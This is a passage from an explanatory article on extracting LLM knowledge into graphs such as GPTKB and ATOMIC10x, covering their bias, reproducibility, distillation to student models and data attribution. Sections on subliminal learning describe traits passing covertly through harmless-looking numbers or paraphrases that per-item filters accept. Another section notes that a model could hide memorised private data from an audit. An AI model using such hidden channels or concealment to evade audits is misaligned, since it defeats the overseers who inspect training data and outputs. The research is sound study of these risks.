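| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
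| Cost of using the model | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Triples judged true in an automatic check | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |

The last row exaggerates the improvement. In version 2.0, the automatic judge received a description of each subject as well as the triple. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that without the descriptions, the share judged true fell to 80.0%, not far above version 1.5. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from descriptions that identified the subject, such as which Munich a triple was about. The first version's 31% is also hard to compare, since the judge rated another 61% plausible.

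Once the graph exists, a single database query can replace thousands of prompts. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it knew more about Chinese or Canadian entities. It answered Chinese, but in version 1.5 of the graph, Canadian entities outnumber Chinese ones by more than three to one.

The same query language gives a quick measure of national bias. Of the nationalities in version 1.5, 31.5% are American, although the United States has 4.3% of the world's population. Only 3.6% are Indian, although India has 18.2% of the world's population.

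Counts from the graph can mislead, as the gender labels show. Version 1.5 labels 196,000 entities female and 168,000 male, which Ghosh and colleagues take as a sign that OpenAI deliberately corrected a bias towards men. They therefore mark ChatGPT's answer that it knew more males as wrong. But only about 22% of the people in the graph have a gender label, and GPT-4.1's output may include gender more often for women.

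The first version supports this suspicion. It had almost twice as many female labels as male ones, yet Hu and colleagues found more male first names than female, 47% to 37%. Version 2.0 has more male labels than female, 70,000 to 34,000. Both the model and the method changed between versions, so either could have caused the reversal.

Counts also depend on how well the graph merges different names for the same thing. Hu and colleagues compared version 2.0 with a version that treats every spelling as a separate entity. That version had 365 eurozone members and version 2.0 had 30, while the true number is 21.

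### Would the same model write the same graph twice?

A description of a model's knowledge should stay much the same when it is produced again. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested this with small graphs about a single topic. For ancient Babylon, they ran the GPTKB method ten times with GPT-4.1-mini, starting from King Hammurabi at a temperature of 0, which should make the output as repeatable as possible. Each run stopped when no new entities appeared, after about three hours and with 1,670 entities on average.

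The graphs were similar in size but differed considerably in content. Giordano and Razniewski compared every pair of runs in two ways. They divided the number of entities that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in at least one, which gave 0.33. They also found that 58.3% of entities in each list had a match in the other with nearly the same meaning, according to a program that represents meanings as numbers.

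The two figures use different scales, so they do not mean that a third of the entities matched exactly and another quarter matched in meaning. If two lists are equally long and their overlap by the first measure is *J*, the share of each list that also appears in the other is

$$\frac{2J}{1+J}$$

which is about 50% for *J* = 0.33. Allowing for different wording therefore raises the match from about 50% to 58%.

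Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the extracted knowledge is "consistent but variably expressed", but in their own results, wording seems to explain only a small part of the difference between the first and second runs. Of 1,060 entities that were in the first run but not the second, 152 had a close match in the second. They also checked 20 such entities by hand. Five were in the second run under another spelling or name. Ten were missing because the entity that should have led to them was missing too, so an early omission can remove a whole branch of the graph.

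The differences are larger for complete triples. Together, the ten runs produced 53,320 different triples. About 32,500 of these appeared in only one run, and 1,160 appeared in all ten. The number of triples about Hammurabi ranged from 14 to 40 across runs. The Celestial Bull, a creature from Mesopotamian myth, had seven triples in two runs and none in the other eight.

Giordano and Razniewski then changed one condition at a time. The table gives the average overlap of entities between runs.

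| What changed between runs | Entities in both lists, divided by entities in either | Entities with a close match |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| The starting entity | 0.33 | 57.9% |
| Temperature raised to 1 | 0.32 | 57.2% |
| The model | 0.27 | 49.7% |
| The language of the prompt, with results translated into English | 0.06 | 28.1% |

Language made the most difference. The Turkish run found 412 entities, while the Italian one had reached 11,759 when the researchers stopped it after 96 hours. The Italian, German and French runs kept producing slight variations on names they already had, such as "government of Elam" and "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Some of the low overlap comes from the automatic translation, but translation can't explain such a range of sizes.

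The languages themselves did not cause the endless runs. In *GPTKB Studio*, a tool that lets anyone build such a graph, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) ran the older method with Llama 3.3 in German and Italian, and both runs finished in under 40 minutes.

Two runs of GPT-4.1-mini had close matches for 58% of their entities, and runs from a mixture of models still had them for 50%. Much of each Babylon graph is evidently material that several models would generate, which is a problem for anyone who wants a portrait of one particular model. The 50% is somewhat too high because it leaves out three models that never finished. One of them, Llama 4 Scout, had produced 2.5 million triples when the researchers stopped it, most of them apparently invented or off topic.

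Repeating the extraction and keeping only what recurs makes the result more stable. When Giordano and Razniewski kept only the entities that appeared in all three runs of a group, close matches between groups rose from 58% to 75%. The published Babylon graph contains the 12,738 triples that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. Repetition also helps separate what the model has learned from random guesses, because guesses are less likely to recur. It doesn't show which triples are true, since a model can repeat the same mistake in every run.

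### Why a missing triple does not show missing knowledge

The Celestial Bull, for example, is missing from eight of the ten runs. Anyone who had only one of those eight might conclude that GPT-4.1-mini had no information about the creature, but the other two runs contain seven triples about it. Even answers to the same direct question can contain different numbers of triples. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times, 52 of the answers had about 21 triples and another 32 had about 38.

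The number of facts a model produces also depends on how verbose it is. In a small test on Babylon with GPTKB Studio, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced 106 triples for each entity it explored and Llama 3.3 produced 10, but it is unlikely that DeepSeek knew ten times as much about the subject. Google's Gemma 4 generated 63,900 facts about San Francisco in Spanish and 51,200 in English. Version 2.0 of GPTKB is smaller than version 1.5, but this isn't evidence that GPT-5.1 knows less than GPT-4.1, because the researchers explored far fewer entities for version 2.0.

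For these reasons, Giordano and colleagues call such a graph a lower bound on what the model knows. This is right for the true triples but not for the total, which includes false triples and repeats. In version 1.5, the automatic judge found 19.5% of the triples false, and Ghosh and colleagues found that at least 2% of the entities were other names for entities already in the graph.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1 could supply some of the graph's missing triples. Each triple stating that one person is married to another should have a matching triple with the two names reversed, but only 16% of the graph's marriage triples did. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 for the missing triple in 100 cases. It gave the expected name in 9, a different name in 78, and no answer in 13.

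GPT-4.1 had already stated each of these marriages when asked about the other partner. It therefore had the information, or at least a guess, but could produce it from only one of the two names, even though this result seems to suggest that most of the missing triples were unknown to it. Some of the 78 unexpected names may also have been correct, because people marry more than once and some of the original triples were probably false.

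ATOMIC10x has even more gaps of this kind. With only ten samples for each event and relation, a tail with a 5% probability under Curie had a 60% chance of never appearing, and nucleus sampling and the critic removed other good tails. If "forgetful" is missing for someone who makes a friend wait, any of these steps could be the reason. The graph also provides no evidence about GPT-3's knowledge outside the seven relations, such as which objects float.

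This matters most when people use a graph to check that a model lacks certain knowledge. Giordano and colleagues report a proposal that developers publish such graphs with their models as a standard auditing aid. Ghosh and colleagues searched version 1.5 for private information such as addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. They found almost none, and describe GPT-4.1's knowledge as "virtually without any sensitive content". But a model that had memorised phone numbers and learned not to output them unless specifically prompted would produce the same graph. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their search gives no formal guarantee of privacy, and that deliberate attempts to extract private data are a separate subject of research.

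## Does the graph show what the student has learned?

The graph is an incomplete record of what GPT-3 knew, but it contains every triple that COMET-distil trained on, which might seem to make the student itself transparent. In a table comparing the two kinds of distillation, Acharya and colleagues claim that the student in traditional distillation "remains a black-box neural network", while a student guided by symbolic representations gives insight into how it makes decisions.

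The claim is true of students that apply extracted rules directly, because anyone can follow their decisions by reading the rules, as with the decision trees of the 1990s. But the survey also describes students that are trained to approximate the symbolic knowledge, and the table applies the claim to them too.

The graph shows what COMET-distil was trained on, but not how the network gets from an event to a tail. COMET-distil is a GPT-2 XL network that only approximates the triples in the graph, and it would have had the same architecture if West and colleagues had trained it on GPT-3's logits.

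A group that needed full transparency could look up events in the graph instead of using a student model. Every answer would be a triple that someone could read, but the group would get no answers for events missing from the graph, which are the main reason to train a student.

### Answers for new events

Raters accepted 96.4% of the triples in the most strictly filtered graph but only 87.5% of the tails generated by the student trained on it. They rejected about one in 37 of the triples and one in ten of the tails, so judging the student by its training data would underestimate how often raters reject its output.

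Part of this gap comes from the test, because West and colleagues used human-written events and a separate round of ratings. GPT-3's acceptance rate was 5.2 points lower on the test than in the graph, so the same changes may largely explain the student's 8.9-point drop. The critic also made the graph easier than the test, because it could discard every triple about an awkward event, while the student had to produce an answer for every test event. West and colleagues do not report testing the student on unused events from GPT-3, which would have helped to separate these causes.

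The graph is a better guide to which tails the student can produce. In *Do Language Models Perform Generalizable Commonsense Inference?*, Wang, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 XL on ATOMIC and two other graphs, then tested it on heads that were not in the training triples. Its answers matched the human-written ones much better when the correct tail had appeared in training. Removing the triples with those tails from training lowered the model's scores on those tails but barely changed its scores on tails that had never appeared. The model had mostly learned to connect new heads to familiar tails. The scores measure overlap in wording, which favours common phrases, so they may exaggerate the difference.

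If COMET-distil behaves in the same way, the 2,000 or so different xReact tails in ATOMIC10x show roughly which feelings it can generate. But they don't show which of those it will generate for a new event.

### What the student knew already

GPT-2 XL had trained on about 10 billion tokens of web text before training on any triples. ATOMIC10x has 6.46 million triples of about ten words each, or some 65 million words, so the graph makes up less than 1% of the student's training text.

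GPT-2 XL had learned enough from web text to give acceptable tails almost half the time before it trained on any triples. Bosselut and colleagues describe training on triples as adapting what a pretrained model has already learned. So when COMET-distil gives a good answer for a new event, the inference may come from the graph, the web text or both. A new student trained without any triples linking lateness to rudeness could still have learned from web pages that keeping people waiting is rude.

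### Traits that the text does not express

A student can also pick up a trait from text unrelated to that trait, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment, which it credits to Cloud and colleagues. The researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers, then train a copy of the original model on the rest. The student is then more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal than it was before training.

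The experiment closest to symbolic knowledge distillation uses ordinary sentences. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second language model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

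The student named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and less than 3 for elephants and wolves, and the result for owls could have been chance. The preference for dolphins rose almost as much, by 18.1 points, when the sentences insulted them. A third language model rejected only about 1 to 2% of the paraphrases that the second had accepted. The researchers inspected rejected paraphrases of the insults by hand and found only nine that had softened or reversed the meaning, but they did not have people check the accuracy of the paraphrases as a whole.

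This is a problem for symbolic knowledge distillation because its critic also judges statements one at a time by their meaning, so every statement can pass while the collection as a whole still carries a trait. However, results vary a lot between traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight further kinds of training data, but when the data were summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely and a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

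### Why it happens, and when

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. An instruction such as "You love cats" changes the teacher's activations much as adding such a vector would. This slightly alters the numbers the teacher writes, and a student trained on those numbers develops a similar vector. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote, the trait barely transferred. Removing the student's vector after training eliminated more than half of the effect.

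Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, disagree in part. They found that students imitated a steering vector if the researchers had added one to the teacher, but not if the teacher had only received an instruction. They also found that adding random noise to the weights of both models made the transfer 2.7 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.8 times as strong in a Llama model. This suggests that the effect depends on details of the weights that have no meaning of their own.

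Nief and colleagues instead emphasise the training method. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with a moderate number of additional parameters and disappeared when they trained the whole network. The effect also depended on context. One student, trained with the default opening instruction of its base model, Qwen, named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when that instruction was present and in 12.9% with no opening instruction.

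Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences when they trained whole networks. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports such transfer in a small model, Pythia-160M, so transfer does not strictly require LoRA.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student have to start from the same base model. For each pair of base models, they trained many students on numbers from a teacher that preferred a certain animal, and compared them with control students whose teacher had no such preference.

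| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median increase among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
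| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models is possible but usually weak. In Pythia, the strongest cases of transfer often needed long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

Ordinary distillation has the same problem. When Tang and colleagues had students write their own text and match the teacher's probabilities, preferences transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. They found this transfer more consistent than transfer through numbers, and it took less training. The comparison is not exact, though, because the teachers had acquired their preferences in different ways in the two experiments.

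### Could it affect students trained on triples?

No published study seems to have tested subliminal learning with commonsense triples. The effect is less likely in COMET-distil than in most of these experiments, because GPT-3 and GPT-2 XL are different base models. West and colleagues also presumably trained the whole network, since they do not mention LoRA. But people use COMET-distil with the same kind of input it was trained on, so a change of context would offer little protection.

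Short tails don't prevent transfer from teacher to student, because it also occurs through three-digit numbers, which are even shorter. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's number sequences with random ones that preserved only how often the teacher chose each number. These still produced 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia-160M, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo-1B. A graph's word counts could carry a signal in the same way, even if each triple is harmless.

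In *I2D2*, GPT-2 XL was both the teacher and the student. Sharing a base model makes it easier for traits to transfer, but the teacher must also have a trait that the student lacks. The *I2D2* teacher was the same model with restrictions on its wording, so it had few such traits to pass on. The risk of transfer would be greater if a research group first gave the teacher a persona or trained it for another purpose.

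Examining the student's weights may work better than reading its training data. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues used a method that identified the transferred trait from the weights in nearly every case. Anyone looking for such traits also needs a neutral comparison, because *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even training on data from a teacher with no special preference can change how likely a model is to express one.

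### Tracing an answer to its triples

Someone who wants to know why COMET-distil gave a certain tail can search the graph for similar triples. A common tool for this is BM25, a formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 finds triples that resemble the answer, whether or not they caused it.

Influence functions try to find the causes. They estimate how the student's loss on an answer *q* would change if it had trained without a particular example *z*:

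$$I(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) shows how the loss on the example changes with each parameter, and ∇*L*(*q*) does the same for the answer. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the example also makes the answer more probable. The matrix *H* corrects for how changing one parameter alters the effect of changing others. For GPT-2 XL it would have more than 2 × 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

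Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested these approximations on invented facts, which a model could have learned only from the documents that stated them. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on these documents, then checked how many of the documents stating each fact each method ranked at the top. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% of them. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10%. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 did well throughout, mainly because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

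Part of the problem is that the usual loss gives little weight to words the model already predicts well. If the model gives the correct word a probability of *p*, the gradient contains a factor of 1 − *p*, which is only 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document by its ten most influential tokens. As a result, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points for six methods.

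ATOMIC10x would be hard for both approaches. Each xReact tail appears about 500 times on average, far more than the 50 documents in the test, and words like "happy" are not distinctive. BM25 could return hundreds of plausible triples with no good way to choose among them.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on real facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, using GPT-2-type models trained from scratch. They used only facts that a model no longer got right after they removed the relevant sentences and retrained it. At most 35% of the ten sentences ranked as most influential mentioned both parts of the fact, and only 26% did for a model trained on Wikipedia. Most of the others mentioned one part. Some of these may have helped the model, but a reader would not find the fact in them.

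### Deleting triples and retraining

The most direct way to test whether certain triples caused an answer is to delete them and train a new student. Sindlinger and colleagues did this for all the facts that their models had learned, removing every sentence they could find that mentioned both parts of a fact and many that mentioned only one. The original Wikipedia model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training text covered well right. The retrained model got 261 of these wrong but about 160 others right, so accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The gains probably came from removing sentences that mentioned wrong answers. With fewer sentences about Warsaw, for example, the model was less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic.

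About 60% of the facts the model could recall before the deletion therefore survived it. The search may have missed some sentences that used other names, or the model could have guessed some answers from related facts. Both could also happen with triples, because the same inference appears in many wordings and under many similar events.

Deleting the examples that an influence method ranks highest can have a larger effect. In a separate test on real facts, Yu and colleagues deleted these examples and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 7% to 30% with the standard scores, depending on the method, and by 23% to 46% with their improved scores.

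Testing single examples takes much more compute, because random differences between training runs can hide the effect of one example. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of removing 50 examples one at a time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check influence scores by retraining.

Deleting large groups of triples is more practical, and West and colleagues in effect did this when they trained students on filtered versions of ATOMIC10x. The strictest filter cut the share of rejected triples in the graph by 86%, but the share of rejected answers from the student fell by only 47%.
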